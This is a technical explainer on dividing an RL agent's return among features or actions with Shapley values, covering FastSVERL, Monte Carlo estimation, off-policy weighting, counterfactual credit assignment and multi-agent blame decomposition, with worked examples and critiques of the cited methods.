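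Explaining return seems to take far more computation. Each coalition gives the agent a different policy in the state we want to explain, and we then have to compute that policy's expected return. Beechey and Şimşek count $2^n \times |\mathcal{S}|$ separate learning problems, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The 4 × 4 Minesweeper board has 65,536 coalitions and about 175,000 states, so it would require more than 11 billion learning problems.

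### Exact shares in small environments

The formula for states that the agent can revisit removes most of this work, because the agent behaves in the same way between visits whichever features are visible. As before, let $d_a$ be the expected discount on returning to $s$ after action $a$. The action value $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the reward collected before the return plus $d_a v^\pi(s)$, so we can rewrite the formula as

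$$w(K) = v^\pi(s) + \frac{\sum_a \pi_K(a \mid s)\,q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s)}{1 - \sum_a \pi_K(a \mid s)\,d_a}$$

The numerator is the change in return from making one decision with features hidden. Dividing by the denominator multiplies this change by the expected discounted number of such decisions. In state 1 of Gridworld-B, an agent that sees nothing loses 6/7 per decision and makes seven decisions on average, so its return falls from 6 to 0.

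Everything in this formula except $\pi_K$ comes from the agent's usual policy. If we know the transition probabilities $P$ under that policy, and there are few enough states, we can compute these quantities for every state with one matrix inversion. The matrix $M = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$ gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state. The ratio $M(s',s)/M(s,s)$ is then the expected discount on first reaching $s$ from $s'$, which we can use to calculate $d_a$. Only the computation for the masked policy still grows with $2^n$, and a behaviour explanation needs that policy anyway.

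The calculation is simpler still if states never recur, because every $d_a$ is then 0 and the ordinary action values are enough. States never recur in Mastermind, since each guess fills another row of the board. In the smallest version that Beechey and Şimşek use, with 8 features, 53 states and four possible guesses, at most 212 action values replace 13,568 separate evaluations.

In a large environment, the action values are themselves estimates. These estimates may be poor for actions the agent rarely takes, and hiding features makes those actions more likely.

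### Monte Carlo estimation

Sampling can also reduce the computation. Beechey and colleagues outline a sampling method for all three kinds of explanation but don't test it. To estimate feature $i$'s share in the probability of an action, they put the features in a random order and let $K$ be the features before $i$. They draw one state that matches the explained state on $K$ and $i$, and another that matches it on $K$ alone. The action's probability in the first state minus its probability in the second is one sample of the feature's marginal contribution, and the average over many samples approaches its Shapley value. Replacing the action probabilities with value estimates gives the shares in a prediction.

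To estimate the expected return $w(K)$, we start the agent in $s$ and let it play to the end. Whenever it is in $s$, we draw a random state that matches $s$ on the visible features and let the agent act as it would there. In every other state, it follows its usual policy. The average return over many such runs, called rollouts, approaches $w(K)$.

The agent has to draw a new matching state on every visit. Suppose it sees nothing in state 1 of Gridworld-B and keeps its first draw for the whole episode. With probability 6/7 it draws a state where it would go north, and then it walks into the wall forever. If it instead draws again on every visit, it eventually goes east, and its average return is 0.

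Sampling avoids exponential computation because the number of samples needed for a given accuracy depends on how much the samples vary, not directly on the number of coalitions. But returns can vary a lot. In room one of the three rooms, an agent that can't see the arrow earns 0.81 or 0 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 0.405. Averaging about 1,600 episodes gives a standard error of 0.01, and halving that error takes four times as many episodes.

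Rollouts also need a simulator that can start in any state we want to explain. Beechey and Şimşek reject sampling for a different reason: the estimates apply to only one state and one policy, so explaining another state, or the same agent after more training, means sampling again.

### Learning to predict the shares

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to output the Shapley values of an ordinary model's inputs directly. Training takes time, but each explanation then takes a single pass through the network. On tables and images, generating explanations this way was orders of magnitude faster than using methods that start afresh for each input.

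Beechey and Şimşek extended the idea to agents in FastSVERL (NeurIPS 2025). To explain return, FastSVERL trains three networks in turn to learn the masked policy, the expected return for each coalition, and the Shapley values.

The first network receives a state in which a placeholder replaces each hidden feature. Its target is the agent's action probability in the full state:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,K}\bigl[(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi_K(a \mid s))^2\bigr]$$

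The training states come from the agent's own experience, and the actions and coalitions are chosen at random. States that look the same after masking can have different targets, so the loss is lowest when the network predicts their average, the conditional average that defines the masked policy. In the three rooms with the arrow hidden, the loss is therefore 0.25 even when the network predicts this average exactly.

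The agent never receives the placeholder. In theory any value outside a feature's normal range works, but Beechey and Şimşek found that very large values made training unstable, so they used values close to that range.

The second network estimates return. Instead of training a new one for each state and coalition, Beechey and Şimşek give a single network both as extra inputs. Let $s_e$ be the state to explain, and let $\mu$ be the policy that hides features in $s_e$ only. The on-policy version collects new experience with $\mu$ and minimizes

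$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(r + \gamma V'(s' \mid s_e, K) - V(s \mid s_e, K))^2\bigr]$$

Here $r$ and $s'$ are the reward and the next state, and $V'$ is a slightly older copy of the network. As in the recursion for return, the value of each state should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

Before each step, the algorithm picks $s_e$ and $K$ at random. It hides features only if the agent is in $s_e$. If the agent divides its time evenly among $m$ states, only about one step in $m$ shows the effect of hiding features.

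The off-policy version reuses experience from the agent's training and learns action values:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(r + \gamma Q'(s', a' \mid s_e, K) - Q(s, a \mid s_e, K))^2\bigr], \qquad a' \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s')$$

The recorded action $a$ can come from any policy, because the reward and next state depend only on the state and the action. Only the next action, $a'$, has to come from $\mu$. Suppose $s_e$ is room two with a left arrow, and only the room number is visible. The stored experience includes a step from room one into this state. The algorithm draws left or right with equal probability for $a'$, so the target for that step is 0.81 or 0. If the arrow in room two had pointed right, the next state would not be $s_e$, so the agent would follow the arrow and the target would always be 0.81.

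The payoff of a coalition is then the average action value under the masked policy:

$$w(K) \approx \sum_a \hat\pi_K(a \mid s_e)\, Q(s_e, a \mid s_e, K)$$

Beechey and Şimşek prove that the first network gives the exact averages if it is flexible enough and training finds the best solution. They have no such proof for the second network because it learns partly from its own estimates, and whether this kind of training converges with neural networks is a long-standing open problem.

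### From payoffs to shares

The third network outputs a number $\hat\phi_i(s)$ for each feature. It learns to make the numbers of the visible features add up to what those features gain:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{s,K}\Bigl[\bigl(w(K) - w(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in K} \hat\phi_i(s)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

No set of numbers fits every coalition if the features interact, so the result depends on how often each coalition appears in training. FastSVERL uses the weights from FastSHAP,

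$$p(K) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|K|}\,|K|\,(n-|K|)}$$

and leaves out the empty and full coalitions. These weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With 36 features, about a quarter of the samples either show a single feature or hide a single feature.

With these weights, the best fit is the Shapley values, provided that the numbers also add up to the total gain. The network doesn't enforce this condition, so FastSVERL divides any discrepancy equally among the features afterwards:

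$$\phi_i \approx \hat\phi_i(s) + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(v^\pi(s) - w(\emptyset) - \sum_j \hat\phi_j(s)\Bigr)$$

The correction should be split equally because the weights treat all features alike, so imposing the condition shifts every attribution by the same amount. In state 1 of Gridworld-B, the return is 0 with nothing visible, 6 with x, 4 with y and 6 with both. The best fit without the condition is 6 for x and 4 for y, which add up to 4 more than the total gain of 6. Subtracting 2 from each gives the exact Shapley values, 4 and 2.

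When the network is imperfect, the correction ensures that the shares add up to the right total, but individual shares can still be wrong. It gives part of the network's error to every feature, including those whose share should be 0. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the network is accurate.

The training loss is also a poor measure of accuracy. Beechey and Şimşek interpret a loss near zero as a sign that the network has learned to explain the payoffs it was given, but a network can have a higher loss and still give exact shares after the correction. In the parliament from the first section, any two of the three parties can pass a vote. The best fit gives each party 0.4 and has a loss of 0.1. The correction then reduces each number to 1/3, the exact share. To measure accuracy, we have to compare the network's corrected shares with exact ones.

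### Tests against exact values

Beechey and Şimşek made this comparison in Mastermind-222, a game with two-letter codes, two guesses and a two-letter alphabet. They explained a deep Q-learning agent and trained the explanation networks 20 times. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the masked policy, the return of each coalition and the shares of the return.

That corresponds to a typical error below 0.1, in a game where returns range from −2 to 1. Whether this is good enough depends on the size of the shares. In states 3 and 4 of Gridworld-B, each coordinate's exact share is about 0.08, so a network that assigned both coordinates a share of 0 in those states would have a squared error of only 0.007.

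Errors also passed from one network to the next. The second and third were more accurate when Beechey and Şimşek trained them on exact values than on the previous network's output. As they expected, the off-policy value network learned faster than the on-policy one because it reuses old experience. They warn that reusing experience works only if it covers the states that the masked agent reaches.

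Mastermind-222 is an easy test for the value network because boards never recur. Hiding features makes no difference once the agent has left $s_e$, so the correct value of $Q(s_e, a \mid s_e, K)$ is the ordinary action value for every coalition. Beechey and Şimşek also tested all the networks on a grid of seven states where the agent can bump into walls. Errors were low there too, but this grid is the only test of return explanations against exact values in which hiding features can affect the same state repeatedly.

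They also compared estimated behaviour and prediction shares with exact ones in Mastermind-333, which has 15 features and more than 100,000 states. They left out return because they considered the exact calculation infeasible. However, since boards don't recur, a feature's share in the return is the sum of its shares in the probability of each guess, each weighted by that guess's action value. Given the exact behaviour shares for every guess, the calculation needs only the action values, about 27 per board.

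Beechey and Şimşek measured how much more training is needed as the problem grows, using Hypercube, a grid with $n$ dimensions and $l$ positions along each, which gives $n$ features and $l^n$ states. They counted the training updates needed to bring the loss down to 0.01 for behaviour and prediction explanations. The count grew roughly as a power of the number of states, but adding features while keeping the number of states fixed made little difference.

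Extra features can still add computation. A grid that goes from two dimensions to six keeps 64 states only if it shrinks from eight positions along each side to two. In most real tasks, a new feature multiplies the number of possible states.

### Games with up to 36 features

The largest tests use four-letter codes from a three-letter alphabet, with four, five or six guesses. The main results concern behaviour, but in an appendix Beechey and Şimşek also train networks to explain predictions and return. They have no exact values for any of these games, so the tests show only that training stabilises and how long it takes.

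| Game | Features | Possible states, at least | Updates for behaviour shares | Updates for return shares | Boards a deterministic agent can meet, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind-443 | 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 731,000 | 679,000 | 244 |
| Mastermind-453 | 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 784,000 | 570,000 | 325 |
| Mastermind-463 | 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 712,000 | 556,000 | 406 |

The update counts cover only the final Shapley network. The network for the masked policy took another 1.1 to 1.3 million updates in each game. The value network's loss never settled, so Beechey and Şimşek trained it for as many updates as the agent had needed.

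They emphasize that the number of updates barely changes as the games grow. The last column, calculated from the rules of the game, suggests a less impressive reason, which is that the agent meets few of the possible boards. If the agent always makes the same guess on the same board, its games differ only in the hidden code, and there are 81 codes. In the six-guess game it can therefore face one empty board and at most 81 boards before each of the other five guesses. The networks learn from boards the agent meets, so a count of 2.8 × 10¹¹ possible states may greatly overstate the difficulty of the task.

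It also makes an independent check possible. Calculating the payoffs of all coalitions is impractical because 36 features form about 69 billion of them, but the exact payoff of any one coalition is an average over at most 406 boards, which is quick to compute. One could sample random orders of the features, use exact payoffs, and compare the resulting shares with the network's. The same check would work for return if the action values were calculated by playing each guess against the codes that are still possible.

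Beechey and Şimşek instead illustrate with an explanation of one board. The agent has made four guesses and is about to guess CCCB. The network gives the largest shares to guesses two to four, which show that the code contains one B and three Cs. It gives almost no credit to the first guess, AACA, which Beechey and Şimşek describe as redundant by this point.

But the first guess is needed to identify the code. Guesses two to four leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. The clue for the first guess, AACA, was one letter in the right place and none in the wrong place, which rules out CCBC. The first guess's small share might still be right, because the agent's later guesses depend on the first clue and may therefore reveal it. The small share might also be an approximation error. We can't tell which without exact values, even if a plausible explanation of the agent's strategy fits the attributions.

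### Keeping up with a changing agent

Beechey and Şimşek tried training the explanation networks alongside the agent in Mastermind-222 to keep the explanations up to date as the agent learns. They updated the explanation networks 1, 2, 10 or 50 times for each update of the agent.

The errors in the prediction shares started low in every case, because the untrained agent's value estimates hardly depended on any feature and the untrained network's outputs were also close to zero. With 1 or 2 updates, the errors rose sharply when the agent's return began to improve, but they stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. Up-to-date explanations are therefore possible, but they can require many times more updates than the agent. The behaviour explanation in the small grid was an exception, as its errors were low anyway and extra updates had little effect.

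### Skipping the network for the masked payoffs

In the behaviour and prediction games, the network that learns the payoffs takes at least as much training as the Shapley network, which learns the shares. Beechey and Şimşek found that they could leave out the payoff network. Whenever the Shapley network needs the payoff of a coalition, they draw one matching state $s'$ from the agent's experience and use $\pi(a \mid s')$ instead of the average over matching states.

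With the arrow hidden in the three rooms, the network then receives a payoff of 1 or 0 for the left door but never the correct 0.5. This works because, for any noisy target $Y$ and any prediction $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[Y] - f)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(Y)$$

The noise raises the loss by an amount that doesn't depend on the prediction, so the best prediction stays the same. Beechey and Şimşek's proof omits the variance term, but the omission doesn't affect their conclusion.

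In Mastermind-222, the shortcut roughly halved the total training for behaviour explanations. The Shapley network reached its final accuracy before the standard version had finished training its first network. It was as accurate as a network trained on exact payoffs, since there was no first network to introduce errors.

The shortcut saves little when explaining return. It can replace the masked policy only in the on-policy version, and the value network, which takes the most computation, still needs training. If states don't recur and the action values are known, however, we can extend the shortcut to return and skip the value network. We can use $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s')\,q^\pi(s,a)$ for a single matching state $s'$ as the noisy payoff, because its average is the correct payoff. In room one with the arrow hidden, the noisy payoff would be 0.81 or 0. If states do recur, the correct payoff is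 a ratio of two averages, and estimating it from a single sample would give a biased answer.

### Learning from old data

All three networks need states in the proportions in which the current agent visits them. If new experience is costly, the only data may come from earlier versions of the agent, which visited states in different proportions. Beechey and Şimşek try to correct for this by weighting each recorded state by

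$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_t$ is the policy that chose the recorded action $a_t$. They use this ratio to approximate the one they actually want, which is how often the current agent visits the state divided by how often the state appears in the data.

It is a poor approximation. The loss for each state doesn't depend on the recorded action, so only the average weight of the state matters. If the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the current one takes, that average is

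$$\sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 1$$

Every state therefore keeps its old share of the data on average, and the weights only add noise. *Online Off-policy Prediction* (2018) distinguishes correcting for which actions a policy takes in a state from correcting for how often it visits the state. The explanation networks need the correction for visits, but the ratio corrects only for actions.

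The weight of a state should instead depend on the actions that led to it. *AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan et al., 2025) shows that the correct weight is proportional to the average product of the ratios for all earlier actions in the episode. In the three rooms, suppose the data come from an agent that chose each door by tossing a coin, and we want to explain an agent that follows the arrow. Each correct door has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, and each wrong door has a ratio of 0.

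| Room | Share of the old data | Average weight from the current action | Weight from earlier actions | Share after weighting by earlier actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 4/7 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| two | 2/7 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| three | 1/7 | 1 | 4 | 1/3 |

The earlier actions give the correct proportions. Using the current action instead would leave the old proportions unchanged, so the average predicted return would be 0.863 instead of 0.903, and the room number's share in room one would be −0.053 instead of −0.093.

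In Beechey and Şimşek's experiments on the seven-state grid, the plain weights made the explanations less accurate than using no weights, as we would expect from added noise. Dividing the weights by their sum in each batch of data gave better results than using no weights, so Beechey and Şimşek did this in all their other experiments with old data. In Mastermind-222, the weights reduced the error, but new data from the current agent gave a lower error still.

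The formula above can't explain these improvements. One possible cause is the division, which slightly favours states whose weights vary little. Those states tend to come from late in training, when the old policy was close to the current one. This effect shrinks as batches get larger, and the experiments don't isolate it.

However, products of ratios can become extremely variable. In a chain of 20 rooms, an agent choosing its moves by coin toss would reach the last room about once in half a million episodes, and that visit would have a weight of 524,288. Che and colleagues reduce this variability by training a network to predict the product from the state. Their method matched or beat earlier ones on most of their simulated control tasks, but the best settings varied with the discount factor. It estimates discounted visit frequencies, so it would need adapting for SVERL, which uses undiscounted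 ones.

### Continuous states

When feature values almost never repeat exactly, as with joint angles, conditional averaging gives all the features equal shares. The single-sample shortcut therefore fails unless we decide how close two values must be to count as a match.

A network for the masked policy still gives an output because it maps similar inputs to similar outputs. Its design and training affect the explanation because they determine, in effect, which states count as similar. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of how often the agent visits each state, which could generate plausible values for the hidden features. They haven't tested FastSVERL on continuous states.

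Exact matching also changes what a return explanation means. The definition hides features whenever the agent is in $s_e$, but a robot may never be in exactly the same state again. If it pushes against a wall and its position changes by a thousandth of a millimetre, it counts as being in a new state, so it sees all the features and moves away. On the usual grid, it would stay in the same state and keep pushing. Explanations of the two versions could differ greatly, as they did in Gridworld-B between hiding the features once and hiding them on every visit.

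### Methods from 2026

Farhadyar and colleagues train the agent to handle missing features by hiding random features from the network it uses to choose actions. A second part of the network fills in plausible values for the hidden features. They compare this with training a separate network to predict an ordinary agent's action values from observations with hidden features, much as FastSVERL does for predictions.

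They calculated exact shares for each agent and used a correlation to measure how well each method ranked the features, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking.

| Game | Network built into the agent | Separate network |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Noughts and crosses, strong opponent | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Minesweeper, 4 × 4 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

These correlations are modest for games with 9 and 16 features, especially since Farhadyar and colleagues evaluated every coalition and so had no errors from a Shapley network. Part of the gap may arise because they scored all the agents on states that an optimal player would visit, whereas the separate network had learned from the ordinary agent's own games. Differences between the agents' action values probably don't contribute to the gap, because the correlations differed by at most 0.06 when they estimated the payoffs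 for every agent in the same way, from boards that an optimal player visits. The shares explain predicted return, so the errors in explaining the return an agent earns remain unmeasured in these games. The method also requires training the agent this way from the start, and Farhadyar and colleagues expect to need something like FastSVERL for larger observations.

Qian and colleagues reduce the number of players instead. Their Atari agents see four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A neural network compresses these into 16 features, and SHAP attributes the agent's choice of action to them. Sixteen features form only 65,536 coalitions, so the same compression could reduce the computation needed to explain expected return. But the features are internal quantities of a network, so someone must still work out what each one represents in the game.

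## How can the return be divided among actions instead of features?

The methods described so far divide the return among the features an agent observes. To find out which decisions produced a result, we can treat the actions in one recorded episode as the players. An agent has to act at every step, so we can't leave an action out the way we hide a feature. We have to replace it with another action, chosen by a baseline policy.

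In the three rooms, suppose the agent follows every arrow and the baseline policy tosses a coin. Replacing one action with a coin toss halves the chance of getting out, just as hiding one arrow does, so each action receives 0.236, the same as each arrow. The two kinds of share differ if the agent instead ignores the arrows, always goes left, and happens to meet three left arrows. The arrows receive 0 because the agent doesn't use them, but its actions still receive 0.236 each because they were correct.

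### Skill and luck

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a small task to show where simpler rules go wrong. The agent's first action takes it down one of two branches. On the skill branch, one choice of last action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. On the luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability whatever the agent does.

If we assign credit by closeness in time, the last action receives the most credit in every winning episode. That is reasonable on the skill branch, but on the luck branch the last action has no effect on the outcome. An agent that learns from these credits becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a lucky win. Losses cancel these errors over many episodes, but the noise slows learning.

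Two methods from 2019 were meant to improve on this. One of them, RUDDER, trains a recurrent neural network to predict the total return from the steps so far, and credits each step with the change in the prediction. For an agent that guesses at all three doors and gets out, an accurate prediction rises from 0.101 to 0.203, 0.405 and finally 0.81. The credits are 0.101, 0.203 and 0.405, the same shares we get when earlier steps always join first. The agent no longer has to wait until the end for feedback. But the prediction also jumps when a lucky event appears in the record, and RUDDER credits the jump to the step where the event appears.

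Hindsight credit assignment divides the probability of an action given what happened later by its probability under the policy. If the guessing agent got out, it must have chosen the correct first door, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. The ratio depends on which later event we use. When the skill and luck branches end in the same final state, we can't learn anything about the first action from that state, and the ratio is 1. Using the return instead doesn't help if the agent acts at random, because it then wins half the time in both branches. Li and colleagues criticise these methods, which compete with their own, but both weaknesses follow from the formulas.

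### Replaying an episode with different actions

Li and colleagues measure an action's effect by replaying the recorded episode in a simulator. They choose a set $Z$ of actions to replace and start from the recorded first state. At each step, the replay chooses an action as follows:

- If the action is in $Z$, the baseline policy chooses a new one.
- If it is not in $Z$ and the replay is in the recorded state, the replay repeats the recorded action.
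- If it is not in $Z$ but the replay has reached a different state, the agent's own policy chooses.

When the state and action both match the record at that step, the replay also copies the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise the simulator draws new ones. The payoff of $Z$ is the return lost through the replacements,

$$f(Z) = G - \mathbb{E}[G_Z]$$

where $G$ is the recorded return from the start and $G_Z$ is the return of the replay. The credit $\phi_t$ of action $t$ is its Shapley value in this game. A coalition here contains the actions we replace rather than the ones we keep, but this makes no difference to the Shapley values, because reversing an order of joining gives another order in the same average.

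By efficiency, the credits add up to the recorded return minus the average return when the baseline policy makes every decision. With the coin-tossing baseline, the total in the three rooms is 0.709, the same as for the arrows. The recorded return discounts each reward back to the start of the episode, so the credits are already discounted, and an algorithm that learns from them should add them up without discounting again.

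For training, Li and colleagues use the agent's own current policy as the baseline, so an action receives credit if it turned out better than what the agent usually does. This works while the agent is still trying different actions. But once the agent always follows the arrow, the replacement is always the same as the recorded action, and every credit is 0. A fully trained agent's credits are therefore uninformative unless we choose another baseline.

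### Luck that changes with the action

The rule for copying and redrawing random events also affects the credits. Consider a version of the skill-and-luck task with two actions, where the agent chooses both at random and its own policy is the baseline. Suppose the agent takes the skill branch, makes the right final choice and earns 1. Replacing only the first action lowers the average return to 0.75, while replacing the last action lowers it to 0.5 whether or not we also replace the first. The first action therefore receives (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125 and the last receives (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375. The same calculation for the other episodes gives the following credits.

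| Episode | Return | Credit of first action | Credit of last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right choice | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Skill branch, wrong choice | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Luck branch, win | 1 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Luck branch, loss | 0 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 |

Li and colleagues report that their method correctly gives zero credit to the last action on the luck branch. The credit is zero on average over wins and losses, but in a single lucky win the last action receives 0.1875. If the replacement differs from the recorded action, the simulator draws the reward again, so a win can become a loss. The last action receives credit for the new draw even though it cannot affect the odds of winning.

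We could instead assume that the random draw would have come out the same whatever the agent did. The last action on the luck branch would then receive 0 in every episode. Both assumptions give the same probabilities for everything the agent can observe, so we can't determine from data which is right. Li and colleagues point out that their assumption doesn't restrict the environments they can handle. But it affects the credit for a particular episode, so someone investigating one accident would need to justify it.

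Their illustration of how shared randomness removes noise uses the other assumption. The agent makes one decision, 0 or 1, and its return is that number plus 100 times the result of a coin toss, which is also 0 or 1. If the toss stays the same, changing the action from 1 to 0 lowers the return by exactly 1. Under the replay rule, changing the action also means tossing the coin again, so the recorded return could be 1 or 101 higher than the new one, or 99 lower.

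### Whether the credits lead to the best policy

Li and colleagues state that learning from the credits gives the same optimal policy as learning from the rewards. They use a policy-gradient method, which makes each action more or less likely according to the credit it receives. They prove that the average update stays the same if every action receives the sum of all the credits in the episode, but their theorem is about giving each action its own credit, which the proof doesn't cover.

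The updates can differ. Suppose there are only two rooms, the reward is 1 with no discounting, and the agent tosses a coin at each door. If we raise the log-odds of choosing the correct second door, the expected return increases at a rate of 1/8. Calculating this rate from the credits gives 3/32, which is a quarter too small. At the first door, both calculations give 1/8.

We can see why by working out an action's average credit when the baseline is the agent's own policy. Each marginal contribution compares a replay that keeps the action with one that replaces it. If the replay has already left the recorded state, the agent's policy chooses the action in both cases, so the average difference is zero. If it is still in the recorded state, the average difference is the action's advantage, discounted to the start of the episode. The average credit is therefore

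$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a] = \gamma^{t-1}\, c_t(s)\,\bigl(q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s)\bigr)$$

where the first action has $t = 1$. The factor $c_t(s)$ is the probability that the replay is still in the recorded state at step $t$, averaged over coalitions with the Shapley weights. At the second door it is 3/4, because the replay always gets there if we keep the first action and gets there half the time if we replace it.

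This factor is never zero, because one of the coalitions replaces no earlier actions. The average credits therefore rank the actions in each state exactly as their advantages do. If no action in any state has a positive average credit, no action has a positive advantage, and the policy is optimal. So the conclusion holds for the baseline that Li and colleagues use in training, although they state the result for any baseline. With a different baseline, the replayed future partly follows that baseline, and the ranking may change.

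The factor can still shrink the credit of later actions considerably. If the agent chooses continuous actions at random, such as steering angles, a replacement almost never equals the recorded action, and the replay may never return to the recorded states. Action $t$ then contributes only when it joins before all the earlier actions. This happens in $1/t$ of the orders, so its average credit is only $1/t$ of its discounted advantage. Li and colleagues designed the method to avoid favouring actions because of their timing, but in such a task it would favour early ones. They haven't tested it on continuous control.

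### Estimating the credits

An episode with 100 actions has $2^{100}$ coalitions, so Li and colleagues sample them. Each replay updates the credit of every action at once:

$$\hat\phi_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\kappa_t(Z_m)}{Q(Z_m)}\, f(Z_m), \qquad \kappa_t(Z) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{T\binom{T-1}{|Z|-1}} & \text{if } t \in Z \\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{T\binom{T-1}{|Z|}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

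Here $M$ is the number of replays, $T$ is the number of actions, and $Q(Z)$ is the probability of sampling $Z$. If a replay lowers the return, every replaced action gains credit and every other action loses credit. The best sampling probabilities favour coalitions that replace very few or almost all actions. With 100 actions, about 7% of samples replace exactly one action or all but one, which would practically never happen if every coalition were equally likely.

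Li and colleagues often use a single replay per episode. The weights $\kappa_t$ then add up to zero over the actions unless the replay replaces all of them, so the estimated credits usually add up to zero, whatever the return was. With 100 actions, about one replay in 290 replaces them all, and the credits then add up to nearly 290 times the difference in return. Efficiency therefore holds on average over many replays, but a single estimate is far too noisy to explain an episode. The noise is acceptable in training, which averages over many episodes.

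A replay can also stop early and use a value estimate for the rest of the return, a technique called bootstrapping. This makes the credits less noisy but introduces bias if the value estimate is wrong. Li and colleagues use a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 to control how much the replay relies on the estimate, and they prove that the bias in each credit is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\varepsilon$$

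where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the value estimate. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the bound is about 1.7 times that error. With $\lambda = 1$ there is no bootstrapping and no bias, and this is the setting they list for their experiments.

### Tests in small environments

The largest comparison uses a 100-step version of the skill-and-luck task. Only the first and last actions matter on the skill branch, and only the first matters on the luck branch. Li and colleagues trained each method from 50 random starting points. They counted a run as a success if the agent chose the best action with probability above 0.9 at every step where the choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

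Without added noise, several earlier methods matched or beat their method. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method outperformed all the others. They attribute this to the replays, which copy the recorded noise wherever the state and action match, so the noise cancels when they compare returns. The task suits this approach because almost no actions affect the state, so a replay can follow the record closely. In a similar task where only the first of 100 actions matters and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, their method succeeded in all of 1,000 runs. The standard policy-gradient methods REINFORCE and PPO succeeded in about 58% and 5% of runs, respectively.

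Another test, Combinatorial Lock, has a chain of 5 to 25 steps. At each step the agent can move forward for no immediate reward or take a shortcut that ends the episode and earns just under half the return of completing the chain. Every run started with one successful episode in memory, so the test measured whether the agent could learn from a known success. Across 20 runs per length, the performance of every earlier method had collapsed by 15 steps, while Li and colleagues' method continued to learn. It needed both the Shapley credits and a replay memory that favours episodes containing actions with large credits.

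Performance fell on the longest chains because a replay that replaces many actions rarely completes the chain. If it replaces ten actions and each replacement has a 50% chance of being correct, it completes the chain about once in a thousand attempts. The method used 16 replays for every real episode in this test, so each episode took 17 times as many simulated steps. It needed fewer episodes than the other methods but not fewer simulated steps in total. In the skill-and-luck task, a single replay doubled the steps per episode, but the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes, so it used fewer simulated steps overall.

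All of these tests need a simulator that can continue from any state a replay reaches. A record of past episodes is not enough, because it doesn't show what would have happened after a different action. For a robot or a patient, someone would first have to build an accurate model, and errors in the model would carry over into the credits.

### Credit depends on the baseline

DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, is an example of using the credits as an explanation. The shortest solution takes 13 steps. Li and colleagues used 4,096 replays to estimate the credit of each step with two baselines.

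With a baseline that acts at random, all the steps received similar credit, though those after the door opened received slightly less. Replacing almost any step with a random action ruins the plan. Whichever action is replaced first, nearly the whole return is therefore lost, and each of the 13 actions comes first equally often. Once the door is open, a random agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance, so the remaining steps matter less.

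The other baseline takes the shortest path towards the goal, ignoring walls. After the door, it would take the same steps as the agent, so those steps received almost no credit. The return went in equal shares to picking up the key, opening the door, and the moves in the first room that the baseline would not have made. With either baseline, picking up the key received about as much credit as opening the door, although neither action gives an immediate reward.

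An action can therefore be necessary and still get zero credit, if the baseline would have done the same. A developer comparing a new agent with an old one could use the old policy as the baseline to see which decisions account for the improvement. A random baseline would be less useful for this comparison, because any action better than chance would get credit.

### Several agents

When several agents act together, we can also treat the agents as the players. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) ask why changing one action in a recorded episode would have changed the outcome. In their main example, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. The treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation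 at step 10.

Overriding the AI would have changed the patient's condition directly and also changed what the clinician and the AI did afterwards. To measure the effect of these later decisions, Triantafyllou and colleagues keep the original action at step 10. The agents in a coalition take the later actions they would have taken after the override, and every other agent repeats its recorded actions. The payoff is the resulting change in the outcome, from which they calculate a true Shapley value for each agent. The later decisions account for about 46% of the total effect.

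The other 54% comes from the change in the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide this part among the time steps according to how much knowing the random events at each step would reduce uncertainty about the effect. These shares aren't Shapley values. Nearly all of this part went to the patient's state at step 13.

The result can be used to assign blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision if the clinician could have predicted the patient's response but not the AI's. Like Li and colleagues, they need an assumption about what would have happened after a different action, and the recorded data can't confirm it.

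The division was tested on 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments. Measuring each agent's effect separately gave totals that differed from the combined effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley values always added up to the combined effect. The clinician's share fell as the clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. This is expected, but it is a weak test because there were no correct shares to compare with.

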